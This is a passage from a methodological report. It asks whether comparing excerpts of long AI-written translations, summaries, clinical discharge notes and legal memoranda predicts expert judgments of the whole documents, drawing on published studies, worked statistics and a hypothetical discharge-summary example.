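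The machine in that study translated each sentence without seeing the others, which made inconsistency between sentences almost inevitable. Current systems can translate whole documents, and more recent evidence looks different. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, had ten professional translators score English-to-Korean translations from nine systems and one human source. They scored some segments (sentences or paragraphs) in isolation and others with the whole document visible. The two sets of scores produced almost the same ranking of systems (rank correlation 0.895). Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the human translations at the top of both rankings.

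For individual documents, the scores for isolated segments explained only 20% of the variation in the scores translators gave with the document in view. Random noise accounts for some of the unexplained variation, since agreement between translators was below 0.25 throughout. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the isolated scores explained 52% of the variation when Kim and colleagues assembled mixed documents in which each segment came from a different system.

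The translators' method of judging whole documents failed to penalize inconsistency. The mixed documents should have scored worse than the coherent ones, because their terms and tone shift from one segment to the next, but they scored 86.9 out of 100, compared with 86.1 for the coherent documents. Yet when Kim and colleagues showed three people matched passages and asked which was the work of one consistent translator, the three chose the coherent passage 87% of the time. The scoring method gave translators no way to record inconsistency between segments, because a document's score was just the average of its segment scores. A lawyer reading both full memoranda may likewise ignore contradictions between sections unless someone asks her about them.

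### Speech and book summaries

In speech synthesis, ratings of individual sentences predicted ratings of whole paragraphs poorly. Clark, Silen and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech*, had listeners rate the naturalness of 103 synthetic news paragraphs, averaging three sentences each, and of every sentence in isolation. The average sentence rating correlated only 0.30 with the paragraph's rating, explaining about 9% of the variation. Correlations were similar for the best sentence (0.35), the last (0.27) and the worst (0.23). Sentence position didn't help predict the paragraph's rating in any consistent way.

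These correlations probably understate the link, because one synthetic voice read all the paragraphs, so quality can't have varied much, and each rating averaged only eight listeners. The listeners also didn't compare two versions of the same paragraph. The results on context are more useful for excerpt comparison. Synthetic sentences were rated higher after other synthetic speech than in isolation, and much lower after a real voice. Part of the change may come from the question, which switched from how natural the sentence sounded to how well it fitted. Still, an excerpt may look worse to a judge who has just read a better passage from the same document, so an evaluator who shows context should show the same amount for both drafts.

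Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used people's judgments of parts to train a version of GPT-3 to summarise books, then had other people judge the summaries of whole books. They split each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. At each stage, people compared summaries by looking only at the text being summarised, either a passage or a set of earlier summaries. Having people read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment.

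To test the result, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular new books and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. The readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries was better. The best model's summaries were on average far worse than summaries by people, though just over 5% of them got a 6. Whole-book summaries also got much lower ratings than summaries from any intermediate stage, because mistakes at each stage carried into the next. The summaries often read like lists of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, given only that passage, reported a marriage proposal.

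That drop shows that a high score for the parts may not mean a high score for the whole. It matters less for choosing between two outputs, since both may drop by the same amount. When readers judged summaries of whole books, the largest models trained on people's comparisons also beat those trained only to imitate human summaries, which suggests that the local judgments carried useful information. However, the models trained on comparisons had also seen far more data, which may explain part of their advantage.

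### When a language model reads the whole

Wu and colleagues had to split the books because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Newer models can process hundreds of thousands, so an evaluator could have one read the whole text, but Domhan and Zhu found in *Same evaluation, more tokens* that language models judge less thoroughly as the text gets longer. They asked models to mark every error in a translation, giving them one segment at a time (about 100 tokens), a whole document (about 500) or five unrelated documents joined together (about 2,700). The models marked fewer errors in the same material when they saw more text at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists of errors averaged about 300 tokens per document, compared with about 1,000 when it judged the same document in segments. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o also became worse at ranking the translation systems.

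Domhan and Zhu tried several remedies. Showing the model five worked examples of similar length barely helped, and the same was true of asking for an overall score as well as a list of errors. Training GPT-4o on human error markings for texts of various lengths helped, as did showing the whole text but asking about one sentence at a time, which is much like highlighting an excerpt inside its document. The table gives the share of pairs of systems that two models ranked correctly.

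| Model and input | Asked about all the text at once | Asked about one sentence at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, one document | 72.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, five documents | 72.6% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, one document | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, five documents | 72.6% | 86.6% |

Judging sentence by sentence took between two and about four and a half times as long, and it can't penalise a translation for leaving out a whole sentence. All the models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be more thorough. The test also favours close attention to single sentences, because the "correct" score for a document was the sum of errors that people marked segment by segment.

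Yan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA-NeMo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission*, built their standard in the same way, but their result was more favourable to reading the whole document. They compared Qwen3-14B, a language model that reads the full document and marks errors, with an automatic metric that scores aligned sentences. They also tried *relative evaluation*, in which the model revises its first assessment after reading all the competing translations of a document. The table shows correlations with human scores, averaged over three language pairs.

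| Method | Ranking systems | Scoring documents |
|---|---|---|
| Metric applied sentence by sentence | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Model reads each translation separately | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Model then reconsiders the ranking | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Model then rescores all translations together | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Model then rescores one, given the others' scores | 0.89 | 0.42 |

The paper's abstract rates the sentence-by-sentence metric above the model, but the model did better in these document-level results, as the paper's conclusion states. (The averages here come from the figures for each language pair, because the paper's printed averages for the second row don't match those figures.) Rescoring all the translations together gave the best ranking of systems but nearly the worst scores for documents, so an evaluator who checked only the ranking would have chosen a method that is no use to the lawyer.

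A language model can also prefer one kind of writer far more strongly than people do. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of LLM judges compared stories by models that reason before answering with stories by models that don't. The panel chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while human readers gave those stories only 55% of their 420 votes. If an evaluator used such a panel to judge the full texts, excerpt verdicts that agreed with people would fail the test. She should use human experts for the full readings, or at least check the model against them on some of the pairs first.

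### The missing direct test

A limited search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no direct test of excerpt comparison on long text from language models. In such a test, some judges would compare isolated excerpts, others would compare the full outputs, and the result would be how often their choices match. The translation studies come close, but their documents are short and most of them use scores rather than comparisons. Physicians have rated medical answers both by the sentence and as a whole, but rating sentences is not the same as comparing excerpts.

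The closest thing to such a test is a small part of *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026), a study of diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Nine people compared the first 35 words of texts from 12 generators and from real web pages, and four language models compared the full texts, up to 1,024 tokens long. Franca and Tong turned both sets of choices into Elo ratings. Across the 12 generators, the human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with those of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest of the model judges, and almost no correlation with those of MiniMax-M3, which rated most pairs as ties.

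Nemotron rated the real text far above every generator's, whereas people who saw 35 words rated two of the generators above the real text. This could happen if generated text gets much worse after the first paragraph. It could also be chance, since the human ratings rest on 300 comparisons in all, and with 12 generators the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.9. The people and the models also read different amounts of text, so the study can't separate the effect of short excerpts from the effect of a different judge.

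A proper test could reuse existing judgments of whole reports. The full reading is the slow part, and experts have already done it three times for each of the 5,651 pairs of research reports. Someone with access to those reports could cut them into aligned excerpts, have new experts compare ten excerpt pairs from each of a few hundred report pairs, and measure how often the excerpt verdicts match the existing ones.

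## Long clinical outputs

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *LongQAEval*) shows how physicians' ratings of the same medical answers change when they rate one sentence instead of the whole answer. The physicians did not compare excerpts, and they always had the full answer in front of them.

### Rating sentences and rating answers

Bologna and colleagues took 100 questions that patients had asked K Health, an online medical service. Each question had three answers, written by physicians, GPT-4 and the open model Llama 3.1. The researchers told the models to stay under 270 words. They hired six physicians, split them into two groups of three, and gave each group the answers to half the questions.

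In one task, a physician rated the whole answer on whether it was medically correct, addressed the question, and told the patient about risks (called "safety" in the earlier version). In the other task, she saw the answer with one sentence highlighted and rated that sentence on the same three qualities. She rated six randomly chosen sentences per answer, and three quarters of the answers had fewer than eight sentences.

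Bologna and colleagues also combined each physician's sentence ratings into an overall rating of the answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect. It passed on relevance if at least one sentence was relevant, and on risks if at least one sentence was about them. The table shows the physicians' agreement, corrected for chance.

| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences | Verdict built from sentences |
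|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The distinction between local, mixed and global qualities would roughly predict this, since warning of the right risks is a form of completeness. Bologna and colleagues give a similar explanation and suggest trying checklists of risks.

The high agreement on correctness clearly shows that the physicians agreed errors were rare, but it is almost no evidence that they would have picked out the same wrong sentence. Even though one wrong sentence was enough to fail an answer, GPT-4 scored 0.98 for correctness, Llama 0.93 and the physicians 0.99. Suppose these scores are the share of verdicts that passed the answer, and that each physician passed answers at random at those rates. Two physicians would still agree about 94% of the time. The study's correction for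 chance is based on guessers picking every option equally often, so it would turn that 94% into 0.87, close to the reported 0.88.

However, when the physicians rated six of the answers again at the end of the study, they repeated their own correctness ratings more often for whole answers (97%) than for sentences (86%). Bologna and colleagues acknowledge that six answers are too few to be conclusive.

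GPT-4o, given the same instructions as the physicians, agreed with them on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with each other. Asking it about single sentences did not consistently help. Its agreement with the physicians is also hard to interpret because errors were rare, so a judge that passed everything would agree with them most of the time.

### Correct sentences in a weaker answer

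The choice between sentences and whole answers changed who came first. The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 1.

| Writer | Correctness, whole | Correctness, by sentence | Relevance, whole | Relevance, by sentence | Risks, whole | Risks, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Physicians | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

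On correctness, the physicians' answers ranked last when judged whole and first when judged sentence by sentence. A rule that fails an answer for a single error should produce lower scores than an overall impression, but here it produced much higher ones. Sampling can't explain much of this, because the physicians' answers averaged 106 tokens, perhaps four or five sentences, so the six-sentence limit usually covered the whole answer. Whole answers scored lower because of something the judges did not find in any individual sentence.

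Bologna and colleagues suspect that the judges were biased towards longer answers. GPT-4's answers averaged 124 tokens and Llama's 170, and the judges may have mistaken extra detail for greater accuracy. If so, the sentence ratings are fairer.

But the judges may have marked the short answers down for what they left out. One of the study's examples is the question "what causes ringworm?" The physicians wrote that the infection can affect the skin, hair and nails, and is usually treated with antifungal drugs applied to the skin. GPT-4's answer also includes the fact that some patients need to take the drugs by mouth, depending on where the infection is and how severe it is. Each sentence in the physicians' answer is acceptable, but a patient with ringworm of the scalp would be better off with GPT-4's answer.

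The study can't show whether length misled the judges or they were responding to omissions. In the first case, excerpts correct a fault in the full readings, but in the second they favour the writer who says less. This is another reason to ask full readers to explain their judgments.

The scores for communicating risks fit the second explanation better. Judges of whole answers saw a large gap between Llama and the physicians (0.38 to 0.03), but it almost disappeared in the verdicts built from sentences. In those verdicts, a single sentence about one risk earned full credit, even if the answer omitted the other risks. Agreement on this quality was low, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

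If a single error fails the whole answer, longer texts are more likely to fail. If a judge marks a random 1% of sentences as wrong, a six-sentence answer passes 94% of the time and a 40-sentence discharge summary passes 67% of the time. When two drafts differ in length, the evaluator should report errors per sentence as well as whether each draft passes.

### Are three sentences enough?

Bologna and colleagues conclude that rating three sentences per answer gives much the same result as rating six. The physicians always rated up to six sentences per answer. The researchers then drew random subsets of those ratings and found that scores based on three sentences had a rank correlation above 0.8 with scores based on all the rated sentences.

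The three sentences are part of the six, however, so the two scores share half their data. Let *r* be the correlation between the average rating of the three chosen sentences and the average rating of the other three. If both halves vary equally, then

correlation of three sentences with all six = √( (1 + r) / 2 )

If the two halves are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the correlation between one half and the full score is still √0.5, or about 0.71. A correlation of 0.8 requires an *r* of only 0.28. A correlation of 0.9 requires an *r* of 0.62, which would be much better evidence that a few sentences are representative of the rest. These figures are approximate for the study's rank correlations because the formula is for ordinary correlations. In shorter answers, the excerpt makes up more of the full score, so the overlap raises the correlation further. If an answer had four sentences with unrelated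 ratings, three of those ratings would correlate at 0.87 with the full score.

A discharge summary of 40 sentences is harder to judge from an excerpt. If its sentences are as loosely related as a correlation of 0.8 implies, three of them would correlate at about 0.58 with the score for all 40, and the evaluator would need nine to reach 0.8. This assumes that sentences in a long summary resemble each other as much as those in a short answer, but they may well be less alike, because a medication list and a social history have little in common.

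Rating three sentences saves little or no time compared with rating the whole answer. The physicians took an average of 239 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate all six sentences individually. If the time fell in proportion, three sentences would take 230 seconds. The saving that Bologna and colleagues report is relative to rating all six sentences, and it may be smaller in practice because a physician who rates three still has to read the question and the answer first.

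Their result does suggest that excerpts could be useful to someone who mainly wants to check facts in short answers. Correctness ratings varied less between physicians when they rated three sentences than when they rated the whole answer, at about the same cost. Even then, the rule that one error fails the answer no longer works as intended, because a six-sentence answer with one wrong sentence would pass half the time.

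### Errors and omissions in AI-written notes

Researchers have also counted the mistakes in AI-written clinical documents, which helps show what excerpts would miss. They usually separate *hallucinations*, statements with no basis in the source, from omissions. Some also count inaccuracies, where the document misstates information that is correct in the source.

The largest count comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes on 25 primary care consultations under 18 set-ups, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the consultation transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

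| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 17% |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of all major errors. A judge who read every note in full, but not the transcripts, could not have directly seen most of the major errors.

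The 77% is specific to these notes. If a patient and a doctor discussed one symptom over five sentences and the note left it out, that may have counted as five omissions. The rates also varied widely with the instructions. In one set-up, GPT-4 made two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. In another, which first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, it made 25 major hallucinations and left out 47 important sentences.

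*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) also found that omissions were common. Doctors compared GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits with the original notes. They found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. Only a third had no errors. The hallucination rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the most common kind arose when GPT-4 filled in words that the researchers had removed to protect patients' privacy.

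Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note seems to make the same kinds of mistake. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians who used such software reviewed 356 of 7,545 notes. The review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that 18% of the reviewed notes had omissions, 11.5% had hallucinations, and 5.3% had an error that could do serious harm if left uncorrected. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians who gave feedback on AI summaries of patients' charts also reported missing information more often than hallucinations.

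Omissions aren't always the most common error. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes a Japanese hospital where reviewers found 19 hallucinations and one omission. Ten of the hallucinations were major, and so was the omission. With only 20 errors, the imbalance may be due to chance, but it may also depend on how the hospital prepared the material for the model.

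These studies mostly used versions of GPT-4, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The kinds of error, and where in a document they occur, are more likely to apply to newer models.

### When equal scores hide different faults

Overall ratings of discharge summaries can miss differences in the number of errors. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians did a blinded review of the narrative sections of AI-written and physician-written summaries for 100 hospital stays. They rated the overall quality of the two versions about equally and had no clear preference, yet the AI versions averaged 2.91 errors each and the physicians' versions 1.82.

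In that study, the average error had about the same potential for harm in the AI and physician versions, but the AI versions were rated more harmful as a whole. On a scale from 0 to 7, the average error scored 1.35 for the AI and 1.34 for the physicians, while the whole narratives scored 0.84 and 0.36. Both whole-narrative scores are low, but the AI's is clearly higher, probably because its versions contained more errors. An evaluator who compared only the worst passage from each version might rate them equally harmful.

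In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The AI summaries scored lower on completeness, higher on conciseness and about the same on correctness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both AI and physician summaries.

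Mehri and colleagues also asked the clinicians whether they would trust each summary for routine use. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. A shorter summary made up for missing information in the total score, but apparently not in the clinicians' willingness to rely on it.

### Which faults an excerpt can show

Asgari et al. and Williams et al. both found hallucinations concentrated in the plan, the part of a summary with instructions for the patient and the next doctor. An evaluator should therefore always include the plan in her sample. Williams et al. found omissions most often in the physical examination, followed by the history of the complaint. Asgari et al. found that major omissions mostly affected the account of the patient's current problems.

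An excerpt may not reveal even a hallucination in the plan. GPT-4 sometimes reported a specialist appointment that nobody had arranged, and such a sentence reads normally. The table lists what a doctor could detect. Its first four examples come from the studies of emergency summaries and chart summaries.

| Fault | Example | From aligned excerpts alone | With the source as well |
|---|---|---|---|
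| Wrong detail | "Severe" narrowing of a heart valve instead of "moderate" | Only a difference between the drafts | Yes |
| Invented content | Follow-up with a rheumatologist | Only a difference between the drafts | Yes, if the source covers every arrangement |
| Omission from one draft | A heart murmur | Yes, if the other draft's excerpt mentions it | Yes |
| Omission from both drafts | Concern about a paracetamol overdose | No | Yes, if the judge works through the source |
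| Contradiction between sections | A medicine stopped in one section and continued in another | No | Only the section that is wrong |

A judge can find a wrong detail fairly quickly, because she can look up the patient's valve in the record. To confirm that a statement is invented, she has to check that it appears nowhere in the record, which can mean reading all of it. If she sees only a short extract from the record, a true statement may look like a hallucination.

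The type of error doesn't reliably predict how harmful it is. On average, hallucinations in the emergency summaries were less harmful than omissions, at 0.42 against 0.67 on the scale from 0 to 7. But the most harmful error was a hallucination, which attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. The next two were omissions. One summary left out that the hospital had activated its emergency stroke procedure, and another left out a patient's eye pressure measurement.

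### Two discharge summaries

Suppose a 74-year-old man goes into hospital with pneumonia. His doctors also find an acute kidney injury and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. They start apixaban to prevent clots and stop ramipril, his usual blood pressure drug, because it could worsen the kidney injury. Two AI systems each draft a discharge summary, and a doctor compares four pairs of aligned excerpts.

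| Section | Draft A | Draft B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Lists all three conditions clearly | Lists all three in a long paragraph | A |
| Hospital course | Explains clearly that the doctors stopped ramipril | Gives the same explanation less clearly | A |
| Medication | Antibiotic and heart-rate drug | Antibiotic, heart-rate drug, apixaban and ramipril | B |
| Follow-up | Kidney blood test in a week, with the date and place | Kidney blood test in a week | A |

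Draft A never mentions apixaban. Draft B lists ramipril among the medicines to take, even though its hospital course section says the doctors stopped it. Draft A wins the excerpt comparisons three to one, so a judge who counts wins would choose it.

From the medication pair, the doctor can see that the anticoagulant apixaban is in draft B's list but not in draft A's. She sees the same difference for ramipril, which A was right to leave out. From the two lists alone, A appears to have missed two medicines instead of one, and B's mistake of including ramipril makes its list look more complete.

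She could resolve this with the hospital's discharge prescription, which includes apixaban and not ramipril. If the evaluator instead supplied the list of medicines the man took before he came in, it would make things worse, because ramipril would look correct and apixaban would look invented.

Neither of B's passages reveals the contradiction on its own. The account of the hospital stay is accurate, and the medication list is plausible for a man with high blood pressure. A doctor who compares all four pairs in order may remember that ramipril had been stopped. If the evaluator gives each pair to a different doctor, which makes their judgments more independent, none of them can notice the contradiction.

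A smaller sample makes the result depend on luck. If the doctor compares only two of the four pairs, chosen at random, she has a 50% chance of missing the medication lists, in which case A wins both comparisons.

A veto for critical errors would not decide between the drafts either, because both contain a critical error. If the doctor noticed only the missing anticoagulant in A, she would choose B, and if she noticed only the ramipril in B, she would choose A.

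Having seen both faults, she might reasonably prefer B. Its contradiction gives the family doctor a reason to call the hospital, and the blood test in a week is another chance to catch the problem. Draft A gives less warning, because a family doctor may wonder why a man with atrial fibrillation isn't taking an anticoagulant, but may instead assume that the hospital decided against it. Neither summary should go out uncorrected, but the three-to-one result was a poor guide to which was safer.

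### Checks on the whole document

Five checks would cover the faults that the excerpts missed or left ambiguous:

1. *Start from the record.* The doctor lists every medicine that the hospital started, stopped or changed, then looks for each one in both drafts. This finds the missing apixaban even if both drafts omit it.
2. *Follow each diagnosis through.* Every condition should have a treatment and a follow-up plan, or a reason for having neither. Atrial fibrillation without an anticoagulant stands out at once.
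3. *Put all the mentions of each medicine together.* A program can extract them. Draft B's two statements about ramipril would then appear one above the other.
4. *Check every instruction against the record.* This covers appointments, tests and pending results, and catches follow-up that nobody arranged.
5. *Ask whether she would send the summary as it stands.* The answer should be separate from her choice between the drafts, since she may prefer one and trust neither.

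The form needs a separate category for contradictions. In the study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating physician records errors in seven categories, one of which covers discrepancies between sections of the same document. If a form lists only wrong statements and omissions, the doctor may record B's ramipril as a wrong entry in the list without noting that another section contradicts it.

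Checklists can be much longer if a language model does the checking. Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, used a 72-item checklist written by clinicians to compare AI-written and clinician-written summaries for 401 newborns in intensive care. The AI summaries scored 0.91 for completeness and the clinicians' summaries 0.67, the reverse of what human reviewers found in the two blinded comparisons. But GPT-4o mini both wrote the AI summaries and scored both sets, and the researchers had refined its instructions after seeing what earlier versions omitted. The checklist is a good model, but people need to confirm the scores.

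The emergency summaries by GPT-4 had a median length of 235 words, and the notes behind them about 800. A doctor can read such a summary in a minute or two, so cutting it into excerpts saves almost no time. The slow part is checking it against the record. Excerpts make more sense for the account of a long hospital stay, which may run to several pages.

If the record is too long to read in full, the evaluator can sample passages from it instead of from the drafts, and ask which draft handles each one better. This reveals omissions, including those that both drafts share. Finding the dangerous ones with a random sample would still take many sentences. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, fewer than 0.6% of the transcript sentences were major omissions, so by the earlier calculation for rare errors, she would need to sample about 520 sentences for a 95% chance of finding one. As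 with the risky passages of a draft, she should read every entry about medicines, test results and follow-up, and sample only the rest.

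## Long legal outputs

*JudgmentBench* provides the best evidence on how lawyers compare AI-written legal work. The attorneys compared whole outputs, not excerpts, so the paper can't show whether excerpt comparison works for legal documents. But it did test how much the attorneys' choices depended on the length of the outputs, which readers can't see from excerpts of equal size.

### Attorneys comparing whole outputs

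The study's 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey built to resemble work at large law firms. One task is to draft questions for a first interview with a client who is being sued. Another is to explain to a company what it must not do between signing a deal and closing it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs for each task at three levels, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. The researchers set the level by telling the model how well to perform on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. They could then check which way of judging ranked the outputs in the intended order.

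The 51 attorneys had a median of ten years' experience. They alternated between two methods from task to task. In one, an attorney scored three outputs, one from each level, against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. In the other, the attorney compared three such outputs in pairs and had to pick a winner each time. The attorneys produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

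| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling each task's judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in which the intended better output won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 min | 4.73 min |

The correlation of 0.908 makes the attorneys look more reliable than they were individually, because it pools about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each comparison is right 67% of the time and they are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons actually put 91% of the pairs in the intended order. A lawyer choosing between two drafts makes only one comparison, so the 67% figure applies to her.

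The rubrics may have done badly partly because of their criteria. When attorneys scored outputs from two different levels, both outputs earned the same points on about three quarters of the criteria. Better rubrics might separate the levels more clearly, so the study is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against scoring in general.

The most experienced attorneys were the least likely to choose the output intended to be better. Those with at least 20 years of practice chose it 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven attorneys, so the difference may be due to chance. They may also have wanted something from a legal document that the six qualities don't capture.

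Many of the attorneys who compared whole outputs probably skimmed them. The word counts in the study suggest that a typical pair contained around 3,000 words, which takes about 12 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but the median comparison took less than two minutes. Part of the gap is due to repetition, since each attorney saw the same three outputs in all three comparisons on a task and the later ones needed less reading. The researchers acknowledge that some of the time saved may also come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer output. The attorneys' choices are therefore a weaker standard for testing excerpts than choices made after a careful reading.

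### When the weaker draft is longer

The intended better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs, so an attorney who always picked the longer output would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. The attorneys matched it less often, so they clearly weren't choosing by length alone. But length could still have influenced many of their choices.

To find out, the researchers asked 12 of the attorneys to judge 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent output in each pair and had the same model rewrite the weaker one at the same quality setting. The new version was longer than the excellent output by about as much as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent output had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000.

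| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent output chosen before | Excellent output chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The researchers separate the effect of length from everything else with a simple model. Let *L* be the advantage that an output gets from being longer, and *Q* the advantage that the excellent output has for other reasons. If being longer helps it exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, then

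before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

*L* is half the difference between the two figures, about 13.3 points, and 50% + *Q* is their average, 57%. So about two thirds of the excellent output's original advantage was associated with its length, and it would win about 57% of comparisons if both outputs were equally long. With only 12 attorneys, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

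The study's results for LLM judges call for the same caution, because the researchers reversed the lengths only for people, and a model could have scored well by preferring long answers. All eight models tested matched the intended order more often when comparing outputs than when using the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended better output in 89% of comparisons, far more often than the attorneys did.

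### Padding and coverage

It isn't clear whether the attorneys were wrong to favour the longer drafts. A long memorandum may be repetitive, or it may cover exceptions that a short one omits. Rewriting may also have added useful analysis, in which case some drafts labelled "weaker" were no longer weaker.

As with the physicians' ratings of short medical answers, comparing excerpts of equal length corrects a bias if the attorneys were rewarding padding, but it hides a real strength of the longer draft if they were rewarding coverage. Coverage probably accounts for some of the effect, because completeness was one of the six qualities that defined the intended order.

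An evaluator could separate the two explanations by lengthening the same draft in two ways, once by repeating points already made and once by adding relevant new ones. Attorneys would be responding to length if they preferred each longer version to the original equally often, and to coverage if they preferred only the version with new points.

The 57% figure also suggests that there may be little difference left to detect between drafts once length is hidden. If judges chose the excerpt from the intended better draft 57% of the time, nine independent excerpts would give the right verdict about 67% of the time, which is no better than one attorney comparing the whole outputs. Closer reading could raise the rate for excerpts, but overlap between excerpts from one document would reduce the benefit of using nine. Nobody has measured either effect on legal work.

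Length can still bias comparisons of aligned excerpts, though on a smaller scale, because one of two matching passages will often be longer. In the original comparisons, the attorneys chose the intended better output about as often when the length gap was under 337 words (64%) as when it was over 961 (66%), possibly because they noticed which output was longer but paid little attention to how much longer. An evaluator should therefore record the length of every excerpt and check whether the longer one wins suspiciously often, even when the differences are small.

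### Scoring legal text unit by unit

Several methods check directly for missing content by breaking a legal text into small units and scoring them. These methods don't involve judges comparing excerpts, but an evaluator can use the same techniques to find omissions.

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, began by asking four lawyers how they review someone else's work. The lawyers broadly described checking an answer one assertion at a time, then looking in the source for anything it had left out. In LeMAJ, a language model does the same. It splits an answer about a contract into *legal data points*, which are self-contained pieces of information, and tags each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then adds a point tagged "missing" for each important thing that the answer should have included. The tags give three scores:

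correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

recall = correct / (correct + missing)

One of the paper's examples is an answer about payment terms that makes two correct points and an irrelevant one, but omits that the supplier may suspend the service if the customer pays late. Its correctness is 2/2, so a judge who looked only for false statements would give it full marks, but its precision and recall are both 2/3.

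Omissions were far more common than false statements in the answers. On a test set drawn from nine types of contract, human experts tagged 901 points as correct, 362 as irrelevant, 24 as incorrect and 857 as missing. Someone who read only the answers could have found the 24 incorrect points but could not have seen the 857 missing ones directly. The answers came from an older model, and lawyers disagree about what an answer needs to include, so the ratio will vary. Still, omissions also outnumbered false statements in AI-written clinical notes.

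Splitting answers into units, called legal data points, helped lawyers agree on correctness but not on relevance. When two experts scored 150 answers as wholes, they agreed on correctness for 77% and on relevance for 53%. When they judged the legal data points instead, agreement was 88% on correctness and 54% on relevance. The relevance score includes omissions, so dividing the answers did little to help the experts agree on what was missing. The correctness figures are not adjusted for chance agreement, and high agreement is easier to reach because most answers were correct.

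DeCE (Decomposed Criteria-Based Evaluation, 2025) checks for false statements and omissions separately. *Thomson* (2026), by the developers of DeCE, describes two independent procedures. The precision procedure extracts the facts in the AI's answer and checks each against a reference answer. The recall procedure draws up criteria from the reference material and checks whether the AI's answer meets each one. These criteria, like the list of jobs used to align two drafts, never come from the answer being judged.

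*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists that experts wrote or validated for each type of document. Its two legal tasks are summarising a case from its court filings, which has a 26-item checklist, and writing a statement of facts, which has a 41-item checklist. A language model records what the AI's output contains on each item, or enters "N/A" if it contains nothing. A second set of entries comes from a reference written by a person. Another model then compares the two sets item by item. An item counts as an omission if it has an entry for the reference but "N/A" for the output.

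A checklist that records only whether a topic appears would miss many faults. Across all 11 tasks in the benchmark, the models wrote something on over 67% of the items, but the best model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 26.8%. The scoring was strict, since an item counted towards recall only if the output contained everything in the reference entry, and the models are well out of date. But a section called "Limitation period" may still give the wrong period, and a lawyer who checks a memorandum from its headings could miss the error.

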